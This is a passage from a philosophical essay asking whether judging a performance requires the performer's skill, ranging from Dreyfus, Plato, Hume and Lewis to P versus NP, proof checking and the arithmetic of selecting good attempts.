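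Dreyfus may not deny that experts assess what they do. He says that an expert tennis player may be unaware of the angle of her racket and unable to represent the position she is aiming for, yet she senses whether she is getting closer to it or further away. He compares this to the children's game in which one player says "hot" or "cold" while the other searches without knowing where the object is. B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus later restated the model in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), and their experts are also sensitive to how well things are going. They describe nurses who notice a change in a patient's colour or eyes before the monitors register anything, and who know when to reassess the patient's condition.

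The disagreement is mostly about what form an assessment takes. Löwenstein insists it must involve concepts and amount to knowledge of a fact, even if the expert could only express it by pointing and saying "that was a good one". Dreyfus thinks a felt tension is enough. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that many predators learn to block their prey's escape instead of chasing it, though they cannot deliberate. Anyone who counts this as skill will probably find Löwenstein's requirement too strict, but can still accept that a skilled animal must be sensitive to what is working.

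A felt tension may not be enough for judging, however. Dreyfus uses a soap bubble to show that a movement can reach its goal without a representation of it. The bubble becomes round because each part of the film responds to the forces near it. Unlike the bubble, which judges nothing, the tennis player feels when something is off. But suppose she has this feeling only while she is swinging, and cannot tell good swings from bad when she watches other people or sees herself on video. She could control her stroke but could not judge tennis from the side of the court. Löwenstein assumes that whatever guides a performer's own acts also applies to other people's. That is plausible for knots, which the sailor can inspect in the same way whoever tied them, but less obvious for skills that people control largely by feel.

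### Speakers and grammar

Fluent speakers seem to fit Löwenstein's thesis well. They notice odd sentences at once, and Waights Hickman observes in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence* that a speaker can know her verdict on a sentence is right without being able to say why. The speaker resembles the sailor in this respect.

The philosopher Michael Devitt challenged this picture in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). His opponents hold that speakers implicitly know the rules of their language. According to Waights Hickman, Devitt accuses them of confusing the language with the competence of its speakers. The rules that describe English sentences need not be rules that anyone's mind uses to produce them. Devitt compares speakers to insects, birds and machines. A bee's dance, for example, follows rules about the direction of food that no bee has to know. Speakers may be similarly ignorant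 of their language, and if so, their fluency gives them no special authority about grammar. Devitt thinks that when they call a sentence bad, they are giving an opinion about something they have observed, and that linguists may well have better opinions.

Waights Hickman replies that people, unlike these machines, use language intentionally. Their reasons explain what they say, and those reasons can come from knowing the language but not from being ignorant of it. This reply seems more convincing for meaning than for grammar. A speaker may say "lend" and not "borrow" because she knows what the words mean, but she rarely has a reason for putting an adjective before its noun.

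Löwenstein can accept much of what Devitt says. A speaker may know none of the rules and have no special authority, but still be able to tell most good sentences from bad ones. A counterexample to Löwenstein's thesis would have to be a fluent speaker who could not do this. Imagine a small child who talks fluently. Her father says, "Juice the want I", and asks whether he said it properly. She answers that there is no juice left. She may not understand the question, but suppose that rephrasing it doesn't help. She does restart her own sentences when they go wrong. If these corrections involve no assessment, Löwenstein has to say that she doesn't know how to speak, which is hard to believe. If they count as assessments, his thesis survives, but the judging it requires of a performer may be no more than noticing one's own slips.

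### Artists who misjudge their own work

Great artists are sometimes poor critics of their own work. In the *Polemical Introduction* to *Anatomy of Criticism* (1957), the literary critic Northrop Frye recalls that Ibsen thought *Emperor and Galilean* his greatest play, and comments that "Ibsen is an indifferent critic of Ibsen." He gives Wordsworth's preface to the *Lyrical Ballads* about a B plus as criticism of Wordsworth. He also argues that Dante, in writing a commentary on part of his own *Paradiso*, was just one more of Dante's critics, whose remarks have special interest but no special authority.

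These examples show that writing well does not make someone a good critic, but Löwenstein doesn't claim that it does. He requires only some ability to assess, and someone with that ability can still misjudge important cases. Ibsen may also have had personal reasons for preferring one play, as people often do when they judge their own work. Ranking one's finished plays is also a different task from noticing that a scene drags and cutting it, and a playwright who couldn't do the latter would find it very hard to revise. Some of what Frye discusses concerns meaning rather than quality, such as Ibsen's statement that certain episodes in *Peer Gynt* were not allegorical.

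Frye adds that a poet "cannot talk about what he knows". If so, a poet's poor criticism may be a failure to put a judgment into words, and the poet may be in the same position as the sailor boy.

### Dependence in one direction

A harder case for Löwenstein would be a songwriter who writes a good song every week, never revises and cannot tell her songs from weak imitations. She has generative competence, since she reliably writes good songs, but Löwenstein would say that she has a mere ability and does not know how to write songs. His thesis therefore shows at most that someone who performs well without being able to judge would lack know-how, not that such a person is impossible.

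Whether such a songwriter could exist is a separate question, and the answer probably depends on the activity. Löwenstein points out that the standards for some activities keep changing. A joke that surprised an audience an hour ago will not surprise it again, so a comedian who could not tell stale jokes from fresh ones would soon stop being funny. The standards for adding single digits stay the same, so someone could more easily do it without judgment.

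If Löwenstein's thesis holds, anyone who knows how to dive can judge dives to some extent, though a coach may be able to judge them without knowing how to dive. A champion might only be able to tell a clean dive from an obvious failure, and so be a much worse judge than her coach. If the thesis fails, either ability can occur without the other, and a diving federation that recruits former champions as judges could not assume that they can judge at all.

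## Judging a result and judging the skill behind it

A dive leaves nothing behind, so a judge can assess only the performance. A joiner makes a chair that people who never saw him work can sit in, examine for the quality of its joints, or take to be mended. These people may be judging quite different things, and Ryle's claim that a judge needs some of the performer's skill may be more plausible for some of their judgments than for others.

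### Four questions about one chair

Suppose a joiner sells a kitchen chair to a family. The family wants to know whether it is comfortable and steady enough to sit on at dinner. An examiner from a furniture makers' guild would check whether it meets the rules of the craft, such as tight joints and grain that runs along the legs, since a leg with the grain across it snaps easily. A rival joiner may wonder how much skill it took to make. When the chair begins to creak, a repairer must find out what went wrong and how to mend it.

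The answers can differ. A chair may be comfortable for years even though the joiner packed its loose joints with glue, while one with perfect joints may have a seat too high for anyone's feet to reach the floor. A plain chair with a back that curves in two directions may take more skill to make than one covered in simple carving. Only the family and the examiner are asking how well the chair meets standards for chairs. The rival's question about skill is different, because an excellent chair can be easy to make, and the repairer needs to know about causes as well as standards.

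A person has to know what the chair is for to answer any of these questions well. In *A Preface to Paradise Lost*, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1942) made this the first qualification for judging any piece of work, "from a corkscrew to a cathedral". He argued that someone who thinks a corkscrew is for opening tins has nothing useful to say about it. Kant similarly held, in *The Critique of Judgement*, that people can find a natural object beautiful without knowing of any purpose it has, but need a concept of what a work of art is meant to be in order to judge it.

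It is easy to know what a chair is meant to do, but it may not be easy with a long poem. Lewis had often seen used copies of the great narrative poems with a few lines underlined on the first two pages and nothing marked after that. He guessed that these readers had been looking for the striking single lines found in short lyrics, and had given up when the poem worked differently. They lacked an idea of what a narrative poem is meant to do, which a reader can have without being able to write one.

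### The authority of users

In the *Republic*, Plato ranks users above makers. He says every object involves three arts: using it, making it and imitating it. A painter can paint reins and a bit without knowing what makes them good. Plato argues that the cobbler and the smith who make them don't know this either, and that only the horseman does. His reason is that the goodness of any tool, animal or action depends entirely on the use it is for, and people learn how well a thing serves by using it. So the flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well in playing, and the maker obeys. Plato concludes that the player has knowledge of good and bad flutes, while the maker has only right belief, which he gets by listening to the player.

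This ranking is about where their opinions come from, and the player's need not be more accurate. A maker whose beliefs are right will accept and reject the same flutes as the player. If he has listened to hundreds of players, he may judge a new flute better than someone who has owned only two. Paul Shorey, who translated Plato's dialogue, notes that the poet Coleridge took the opposite view, that a groom knows more about horses than his master. A groom doesn't make horses, but he spends all day with them, which suggests that the amount of experience may matter more than being the user.

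The flute-player is also a problem for Ryle. She has practised playing flutes for years, but making them is a different kind of performance. If she can judge flute-making, then a judge doesn't need any of the maker's skill. Ryle could reply that she judges only the flute. The reply is fair if she can say only that the low notes are slow to sound, because the fault could be due to either bad work or poor wood.

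Aristotle, in *Politics*, uses the same idea to defend the power of ordinary citizens to elect officials and hold them to account. According to *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many* (Hatzistavrou, 2021), this part of the discussion concerns the constitution of the Athenian lawgiver Solon, under which the people elected and inspected officials who came mainly from the wealthy. An opponent might object that only a physician can judge whether another physician has treated a patient correctly, and that officials should likewise answer only to their peers. The opponent could say the same about elections, since choosing a geometer rightly takes knowledge of geometry.

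Aristotle replies that an intelligent man who has studied medicine can judge it as well as those who practise it. He also argues that citizens who judge poorly one at a time may judge as well as the experts, or better, when they judge together. He adds that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

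The feast is the clearest of these cases of judging without a maker's skill or anything like it, because a guest can eat without training, unlike a pilot, who must learn to steer. The family with the new chair is in the guest's position. If the chair hurts the mother's back, she knows that it does not suit her. A joiner might have predicted this from the height of the seat, but whether he was right would depend on how the chair felt to her.

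But her authority is narrower than it seems. A chair that is comfortable for five minutes in a shop may be painful after an hour, and one that suits her may not suit her tall son. A joiner who has sold five hundred chairs and dealt with the complaints may well judge better than any single sitter whether the chair would suit most buyers.

### Learning the rules without the craft

The family can't learn much about whether a chair meets the rules of joinery by sitting in it. They might ask a joiner, though perhaps someone who had only studied joinery could judge it too. Kant separates skill from knowledge with the example of the anatomist Petrus Camper, who described exactly how the best shoe must be made but, Kant was sure, could not have made one. Something takes no skill in this sense if a person can do it as soon as he knows what to do. Kant adds that common people in his part of the country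 said jugglers' tricks were mere knowledge, since anyone who knew the trick could do it, but never said this about walking a tightrope.

Camper's description does not prove that he could pick out a badly made shoe on a shelf. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume explains how someone might learn to do that. A person looking at an unfamiliar kind of work has a confused impression of it and can say at most that the whole is beautiful or ugly. With experience, he begins to notice the merits and faults of each part and to judge how much they matter. Hume says that practice makes people skilled at judging work, just as it makes them skilled at doing it.

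The "practice in a particular art" he recommends consists of looking at many works of one kind, returning to an important work several times, and comparing better with worse, though the phrase alone could mean practice in making things. Somebody who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting, because even the worst has some bright colours and some likeness to its subject. A guild could train an examiner this way by giving her hundreds of good and bad joints to inspect, without ever having her make one.

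Hume requires a good critic to have good sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, but not the ability to make anything. A maker may find it harder to be free from prejudice, since Hume warns against critics who cannot forget that they are the author's rivals. For example, a joiner judging a competitor's chair knows a great deal about joints, but he also has a reason to find fault because he wants the customer to buy the next chair from him.

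Kant separates the two abilities even more sharply in the fine arts. Judging beautiful things takes taste, while producing beautiful art takes genius, by which he means an inborn talent for making original works that serve as models for others. He calls taste a critical faculty, not a productive one. He thinks people can often recognise genius without taste in one would-be work of art and taste without genius in another. A sermon or a table setting, for example, can be in perfect taste without being a work of fine art.

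But an artist needs both. On Kant's account, a poet finds the right form for an idea by trying one version after another until his taste is satisfied, rather than in a burst of inspiration. Like Löwenstein, then, Kant thinks that making requires the ability to judge, but not the reverse. He reaches this conclusion mostly by defining his terms, however. If taste is by definition the ability to judge, it follows that taste alone does not produce poems. It does not follow that anybody develops good taste in poetry without ever having tried to write any.

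### Whether only poets can judge poets

In 1763 James Boswell and two friends published a pamphlet attacking *Elvira*, a tragedy by David Mallet. One of the friends, Dempster, later felt that they had hardly had the right, since neither he nor Boswell could have written a tragedy nearly as good. According to Boswell's *Life of Johnson*, Samuel Johnson answered that one may abuse a tragedy without being able to write one, just as one may scold a carpenter for a bad table without being able to make a table, since "it is not your trade to make tables."

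Johnson was answering a doubt about who is entitled to complain, and on that point he seems plainly right. Being entitled to complain does not make the complaint correct, however. A customer whose soup slides off the table knows that the table is bad and has every right to be angry, but he may be wrong if he tells the carpenter that the wood was too green. Similarly, a spectator who was bored by *Elvira* can say so with some authority, but may be wrong to blame the third act.

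The poet T. S. Eliot seemed to take Dempster's side in a 1936 essay on John Milton's verse. Eliot (1968) says in *Milton* that "the only jury of judgment" for his criticisms of Milton is the ablest poets of his own time. Lewis, who was about to lecture on Milton and did not count himself among those poets, took the remark as an example of the view, which had been spreading for a century, that only poets can judge poetry. He argued that nobody could use such a rule.

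If only poets can judge poetry, then Lewis, who is not a poet, cannot judge what Eliot says about Milton and must ask the best living poets whether it is right. But to identify them he would have to judge poetry, and under this rule his judgments are worthless. He cannot ask Eliot for a list of names either, since he has no way to tell whether Eliot is a poet. Nobody outside the group could check the poets' praise of one another.

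Lewis then argues that the rule prevents poets from judging poetry too. Under it, Eliot can recognise other poets only if he is one. But "I am a poet" is a judgment about the quality of some poems, and it counts only if he is a poet, so he has to assume what he is trying to establish. Lewis concludes that under the rule no honest person could criticise any poetry, including his own.

The argument about outsiders is the stronger of the two. An outsider could rely on indirect evidence, such as prizes or a lasting reputation, only if the people who gave the prizes or kept the poems in print could tell good poems from bad. A patient who can't operate can still find out which surgeons' patients survive, because outsiders can recognise survival. Outsiders could find good poets in a similar way if they could recognise some of what good poems do for readers, but under the rule they can't recognise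 even that.

The argument about the poets proves less. People have to use their eyes to check their eyesight, but they can see perfectly well before checking it. Likewise, a real poet might judge poems correctly before proving that he is a poet. Because of the circle, he couldn't convince somebody who doubted him, but the rule was about who can judge, not who can prove that they can.

Anyone who restricts judging to a qualified few faces a similar difficulty. Hume, who does so, admits that it is awkward to say how one tells true critics from pretenders. He answers that whether someone is a true critic is a question of fact, which people can investigate like other questions of fact. Without judging any epic, an outsider can find out whether a critic has read many of them or has a grudge against the author. This answer helps Hume more than it helps a defender of the rule, because an outsider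 can find out who writes verse but not which of these people are the ablest poets.

Eliot may not have meant the rule as broadly as Lewis took it, and Lewis says he is using the remark only to start a general discussion. Eliot's essay accuses Milton of having damaged the English language and of being a bad influence on any poet who follows him. In a 1947 lecture, Eliot said that scholars and practising poets should supplement each other's criticism, and that the poet's question about an older writer is what use he is to people writing now. On that question, living poets are the users in Aristotle's sense, because they try to learn from Milton's style and find out whether it helps them. It would therefore be reasonable to ask them first.

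### Skilfulness and what the result is worth

Lewis recognizes that similar rules sound more reasonable, such as the rule that only a good man can judge goodness or that only a doctor can judge medical skill. He answers that bad men lose the ability to see goodness because they keep deliberately disobeying their consciences, whereas bad poets are usually trying to write well. He adds that people can avoid writing poetry but not acting well or badly. He treats reasoning as a separate case because a criticism of an argument is itself an argument, while a criticism of a tragedy is not a tragedy.

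In medicine and other skills, Lewis distinguishes between judging how skilful a piece of work is, which only the skilled can do, and judging what the result is worth. If judging the result also required the skill, he says, only cobblers could tell us that our shoes hurt. Cooks can say whether a dish proves that its cook was skilful, but he thinks their opinion has no special value on whether it is worth eating. Similarly, he thinks poets who have written the same kind of poem can say how hard it is to write like Milton, but not whether he is worth reading.

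Lewis accepts a weaker claim, that a good poet is reasonably likely, other things being equal, to say something more worth hearing than other people would about the kinds of poetry he has written well and enjoyed reading. He adds that other things often are not equal. This concession fits the cook better than his stricter statement does, because most cooks have tasted far more dishes than their guests, and being able to cook does not make that experience worthless.

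Lewis may also concede too much when he says that only the skilled can judge skilfulness. How hard a chair is to make depends on how much practice people need before they can make one and how often they fail. A workshop owner who has never held a plane could learn both from her records. If her apprentices spoil one in twenty carved panels but half of the curved backs, she has good evidence that the curved backs take more skill. A master joiner who has not spoiled a curved back in thirty years might have forgotten that making one was ever difficult.

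But records only cover familiar kinds of work. The owner would have to guess about a new design, while the joiner could imagine cutting it and foresee where the saw would bind. The joiner would also be better at telling how much of a good result came from skill rather than luck or an easy piece of wood. So makers seem to have an advantage in judging skill, though it is a matter of degree.

### Finding the fault

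The Roman orator Cicero, in *Brutus*, divides the judging between audiences and experts differently. He says that an orator must inform, please and move his audience, and that the audience decides whether he has succeeded. In the long run, he says, experts and ordinary people agree about who speaks well. But only someone trained in the art can explain which of the speaker's qualities produced these effects, or which faults spoiled them.

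Cicero admits that a crowd sometimes applauds a poor speaker because it has heard nothing better. He describes a famous dispute over a will, in which the lawyer Scaevola argued for the literal wording so carefully and elegantly that no ordinary listener could imagine a better speech. Then Crassus answered for the other side with jokes, precedents and an appeal to what the dead man had obviously intended. Cicero says that a listener who had admired Scaevola would now despise himself for having judged so badly. An expert would have seen both the merits and the limits of the first speech. Hearing the second speech was enough to correct the listener's verdict, but it would not have enabled him to tell Scaevola what to change.

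The same holds for the creaking chair. The family can hear the creak and perhaps trace it to the left back leg. Finding the cause takes knowledge of what makes chairs creak, for example that wood shrinks as it dries and that a shrunken rail works loose in its socket. Mending the chair also takes knowing that fresh glue will not hold on old glue. People usually learn such things by mending chairs, but somebody could learn them by watching repairs and noting which ones lasted. She could then tell a joiner exactly what to do while being too clumsy to do it. So Cicero is right that diagnosis takes knowledge most users lack, but this knowledge need not include the maker's ability.

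### Defects that users do not notice

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The people who laughed had no trouble drinking wine, but they missed the fault. The kinsmen had finer palates, though nothing in the story suggests that either could make wine. Hume points out that their taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove.

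Even the best judge of a result can miss defects that don't show in use until something fails. A family may live happily for ten years in a house where the insulation on the wires is crumbling behind the plaster. The lights still work, so the family gets no warning until the wires start a fire. Aristotle's householder is a good judge of draughts and awkward stairs, but not of this. Similarly, a kitchen chair may seem sound until a joint that is half sawdust and glue gives way in its third winter. Plato could reply that the user does find out in the end, but the family wanted to know when they bought the house.

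Waiting to see the result doesn't help people judge a pleasant but useless medicine. Suppose a hundred people with colds take a cherry syrup and ninety are well within a week, and ninety out of another hundred who take nothing recover in the same time. The syrup does nothing for colds, yet ninety customers can truthfully say that they took it and got better. None of them can observe what would have happened without it. Pooling their opinions, as Aristotle proposes for citizens, doesn't help either, because all ninety lack the same evidence.

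Aristotle can allow for these cases, since he claims only that some arts have products that people without the art can recognise. But a hidden defect does not make the maker the better judge either. The chemist who mixed the syrup knows that he followed the recipe, but he cannot tell from that whether it cures colds. Finding out requires comparing people who took it with people who did not, which a statistician can do without knowing how to make the syrup. An inspector with a meter can likewise find a dangerous circuit without being able to rewire the house.

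The point also applies to the officials whom Aristotle wanted citizens to call to account. People who live under a government notice the price of bread and the loss of a war, but they may not notice that the treasurer is stealing until the city needs the money. Somebody has to read the accounts to catch him, which requires understanding bookkeeping but not being able to run the treasury.

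## Reasoning, proof and other cases where checking may need the same skill

A statistician can tell whether a syrup cures colds without knowing how to make it. But a colleague who thinks she has drawn the wrong conclusion from her figures has to reason from them himself to show it, as she did. Several writers have concluded that nobody can judge a performance in reasoning, arithmetic or philosophy without having the skill.

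### Activities that seem to allow no gap

Lewis attacked the rule that only poets can judge poetry, but he treated reasoning as a special case because a criticism of an argument is itself an argument. "Only a rational man can judge reasonings" is therefore true by definition and means only that no one but a rational man can reason. The rule about poetry is not true by definition, because a critic can review a tragedy without writing one.

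This shows that a critic of arguments must be able to reason, but not that he must reason as well as the person he criticises. Suppose someone claims that the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n, and points out that it does so for every n from 0 to 39. A critic may answer that when n is 41, all three parts of the sum are multiples of 41, so their total is too. His answer requires only one line of reasoning, and he might never have thought of a formula that gives forty primes in a row.

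The philosopher David Carr made a similar claim about arithmetic in 1981. Bengson and Moffett quote his remark that it seems paradoxical to say of someone that "he understands multiplication but cannot multiply". Löwenstein, who otherwise denies that judges need the performer's skill, accepts this example. On his account, assessing an activity means applying a concept of it, as a coach does when she classes a movement as a good somersault. Having that concept does not enable her to turn a somersault. But multiplying and checking a multiplication both consist in using the concept of multiplication, so Löwenstein thinks they require the same ability.

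He explains Ryle's example of the commentator on Plato in the same way, because he takes philosophy to be mainly work on concepts. Ryle said that such a commentator needs little originality, but that his comments are worthless unless he can appreciate the force of an argument. If he can, he knows how to do part of what Plato knew how to do, though perhaps only a small part. A reader can notice that a conclusion does not follow but still be unable to think of a question people will discuss two thousand years later.

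Löwenstein's explanation also fits some arithmetic tasks better than others. On his account, people use concepts to give verdicts, such as whether 391 is the product of 17 and 23. The explanation doesn't show that being able to give this verdict includes being able to work out the product. The two abilities usually go together in multiplication because schools teach a routine for finding the product of any two numbers, and most people check a product by going through the routine again.

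Bengson and Moffett make the more limited claim that understanding multiplication takes reasonable mastery of the concept. A five-year-old who believes that three threes are nine because somebody told her so does not have this mastery, while a nine-year-old who has learned her tables probably does. Reasonable mastery requires the ability to do simple multiplications, but not enormous ones. They suggest that grasping what a proof is may likewise require the ability to do simple proofs, but not the ability to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a difficult result about the limits of mathematical proof.

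They also discuss a woman with a neurological disorder who subtracts whenever she tries to add, so that she gets two for seven plus five. They doubt that she knows how to add, unless she does the sum correctly and only reports it wrongly. But if she marked other people's sums without ever making a mistake, she could find seven plus five by going through the numbers from one upwards and stopping at the one she accepts. Someone who can tell right products from wrong ones could find 17 times 23 in the same way, after 391 checks. So anyone who can mark whole-number arithmetic perfectly can also do it, though perhaps very slowly.

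An imperfect marker may need much less skill. An old way to check a multiplication is to add up the digits of each number until only one digit is left. For 17 times 23, 17 becomes 8 and 23 becomes 5. Eight times five is 40, which becomes 4, so the correct product must also reduce to 4. The answer 391 passes, since its digits add up to 13 and those of 13 to 4, while 381 reduces to 3 and fails. The check still involves multiplying, as Carr would expect, but only eight by five. A child who only knows her tables up to nine times nine can therefore catch most wrong answers to long multiplications, though she will miss 319, because swapping two digits does not change their sum.

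### Finding factors and checking them

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Checking proposed factors takes much less work than finding them. Someone who divides 8,051 by the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, first gets a whole number at the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking that 83 and 97 are factors takes one multiplication.

Someone factoring 8,051 might notice that it equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². The difference between two squares equals the sum of the numbers being squared times their difference, so the factors are 90 + 7 and 90 − 7, or 97 and 83. Finding them this way takes some algebra and the luck or insight to think of 8,100, but anyone who can multiply 97 by 83 can check the answer.

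The checker's advantage grows with the size of the number. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) compares how the work of multiplying and factoring increases. With the method taught at school, multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so numbers twice as long take about four times the work. Factoring a number by trying every possible divisor soon becomes hopeless, because every two extra digits multiply the number of candidates by about ten. Much better methods exist, but the best one known when Aaronson wrote was still too slow for very large numbers, and most internet cryptography relied on that slowness.

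### Problems with solutions that are quick to check

Many practical problems are like factoring in that a solution is easier to check than to find. Suppose a host has to seat forty guests at three tables and has a list of pairs who refuse to share a table. She can check a finished plan by going through the list, which has at most 780 pairs. But there are about 12 million trillion ways to divide forty people among three tables, and a computer that tried a billion every second could need 385 years to find one that works. One more guest would triple that time but add at most forty pairs to the list.

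Computer scientists generally count a method as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Roughly, P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient method can check, even if solutions are hard to find. Sudoku, jigsaw puzzles and the host's problem are all in NP.

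Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, people could efficiently find any solution they can efficiently check. Aaronson says this would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nobody has proved the answer, but he reports that nearly all specialists assume P and NP are different. The host's problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient method for solving it would provide one for every other problem in NP. Factoring probably isn't one of these hardest problems, so somebody could discover a quick way to factor without settling the question.

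In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If a proof spells out every step, a machine can quickly check that each line follows from earlier ones. But if a machine looked for a proof of 1,000 symbols by trying every string of symbols, Aaronson says, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. Gödel saw that if there were a much faster method, machines could replace the mental effort of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If P and NP are different, then for some kinds of reasoning no method can find answers as fast as a machine can check them, even though finding and checking are both reasoning.

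These results describe how the work grows in the worst cases as problems get larger, so they are little guide to how hard any single puzzle is. A well-designed program would probably seat the forty guests in seconds, because it would drop a plan as soon as two enemies shared a table. If P and NP were the same, an efficient program for recognising great symphonies would mean that an efficient program for writing them also existed, but concertgoers would not gain the ability to compose.

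### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture in algebra, was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5.

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying. A rule's Jacobian determinant is calculated from the rates at which each output changes with each input. If it is not zero at some point, lists close to that point all give different results, so one can work back from a result to the nearby list that produced it. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, lists that are far apart also give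 different results, so one can still work back.

The counterexample is a rule that turns three numbers, x, y and z, into another three. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it turns (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all into (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from that result alone which of the three it came from.

Part of this is easy to check by hand. The last number in the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the first list this is 0, since x is 0. For the second it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and for the third it is −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The formulas for the other two numbers are longer, and the determinant takes some calculus, but a student who has taken a calculus course could finish the check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry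 dated the day of the announcement.

Finding the rule was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The formulas contain terms with up to seven factors, so one would expect the determinant to contain terms with up to eighteen. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients have to be zero, but three formulas of this kind have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the rule.

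Mathematicians have since worked out why it exists. Tao's version of the explanation starts with the fact that multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, say A, B and C, so the same cubic comes from A times BC, B times AC or C times AB, which is why there are three lists with the same result. Someone could carry out the whole check without suspecting any of this. Tao, who understands it far better than most, says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps.

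### What a checker has to be able to do

Lewis and Carr can be right even though checking is often much easier than finding. Checking a proof means seeing that each step follows from the earlier ones. When the steps are very small, seeing this does seem to include being able to take them. Someone who sees that "the shop is shut" follows from "it is Sunday" and "if it is Sunday, the shop is shut" could presumably have drawn the conclusion herself. But the person finding the proof also has to choose which steps to take. If ten moves are allowed at every point and the proof has twenty steps, the checker inspects twenty moves, while the finder has to pick one sequence out of a hundred billion billion.

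Even a very simple step in reasoning can involve a choice. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or the shop is shut", and the same holds for any other statement put after "or". Bengson and Moffett list this inference among the activities that nobody can know how to do without being able to do them. That seems right, but being able to make the inference does not help anyone see when it would be useful or what to put after "or".

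Ordinary arguments work the same way. A lawyer may spend a weekend looking for the flaw in an alibi before she finds that the train the defendant says he took does not run on Sundays. When she tells the jurors, they see the problem at once. They have to reason to see it, as Lewis would insist, but most of them would never have thought to check the timetable.

Ryle's claim that a judge must have some of the skill is probably true of reasoning, because following an argument involves drawing simple conclusions. Judging an argument therefore has a constitutive dependence on skill in reasoning, but only on a small part of what the argument's author can do. This does not support his claim about embroidery, since a person can see that a stitch is loose without making any stitches.

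### Producing by trial and selection

A person who can check an answer but not find one may still be able to try things and keep what passes. The woman who finds seven plus five by going through the numbers does this. A good judge with very little skill could make many clumsy attempts and throw away the ones she judges bad. Photographers often work partly in this way, as do developers who have a language model write many answers and keep those that a checker accepts.

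How well this works depends on how often the attempts succeed and how well she judges them. Let p be the share of her attempts that are good, h her hit rate and f her false-alarm rate. If she makes N attempts, pN of them are good, and she accepts phN of these. The other (1 − p)N are bad, and she accepts (1 − p)fN of them. The share of accepted attempts that are good is therefore

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

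The table gives some results for a judge who accepts 90% of good attempts.

| Share of attempts that are good | Attempts needed, on average, for each good one she accepts | Share of accepted attempts that are good, if she accepts 10% of bad ones | The same share, if she accepts 0.1% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 11 | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 111 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,111 | 0.9% | 47% |

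A judge who accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones is good by most standards. If one attempt in ten succeeds, half of what she accepts is good. But if one in a thousand succeeds, more than 99% of what she accepts is bad, because there are 999 bad attempts for every good one and she accepts about 100 of them. When successes are rare, most of what a judge accepts will be bad unless the share of bad attempts she accepts is lower than the share of all attempts that succeed. Making more attempts does not help, since it adds good and bad ones in the same proportion.

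The digit check shows the same effect. Suppose a child looks for 17 times 23 among the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and keeps those whose digits reduce to 4. The check never rejects the right answer and accepts only 11% of the wrong ones. But 111 numbers pass it and only one is correct, so fewer than 1% of those she keeps are right. She can do better by adding a different check, which is that the product must end in 1 because seven threes are 21. Only 11 of the 111 numbers do, whereas repeating the digit check would not have removed any. Similarly, a judge who looks twice at her own attempts will gain little if she misses the same faults both times, but a second judge who misses different faults may help a lot.

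A judge who never accepted anything bad could turn any success rate above zero into a supply of good work, given enough attempts. A cook who makes an outstanding hollandaise once in a thousand tries and recognises it nine times out of ten would need 1,111 tries on average to get one. At a quarter of an hour each, that is about 278 hours of cooking, and she would have to taste every sauce with the same care. Blind trial would in practice never produce a proof of 1,000 symbols. So a good judge can in principle become a producer, but she may not be able to do so within her lifetime.

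Selection also requires that bad attempts can be discarded before they do harm. A photographer can take a thousand pictures at a wedding and show the couple twenty. But a surgeon can't discard a bad incision, and a diver in a competition has to accept the score for the dive she did, so judging the result well can only help them with the next attempt.

Selection takes much less work if the judge can assess unfinished work. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. A thief who learns only whether the lock is open may have to try all of them, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most forty tries. Aaronson uses a similar contrast to answer creationists who compare evolution to a tornado that assembles an airliner in a junkyard. The expected number of tornadoes would grow exponentially with the number of parts, while simulations of evolution often find good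 solutions in a number of steps that grows far more slowly. A poet who can tell that a first line is promising doesn't have to write thousands of complete sonnets to find a good one. But judgments of unfinished work can mislead, for example when a chess player rejects a winning sacrifice because it seems to lose a piece for nothing.

### Where checking is hard

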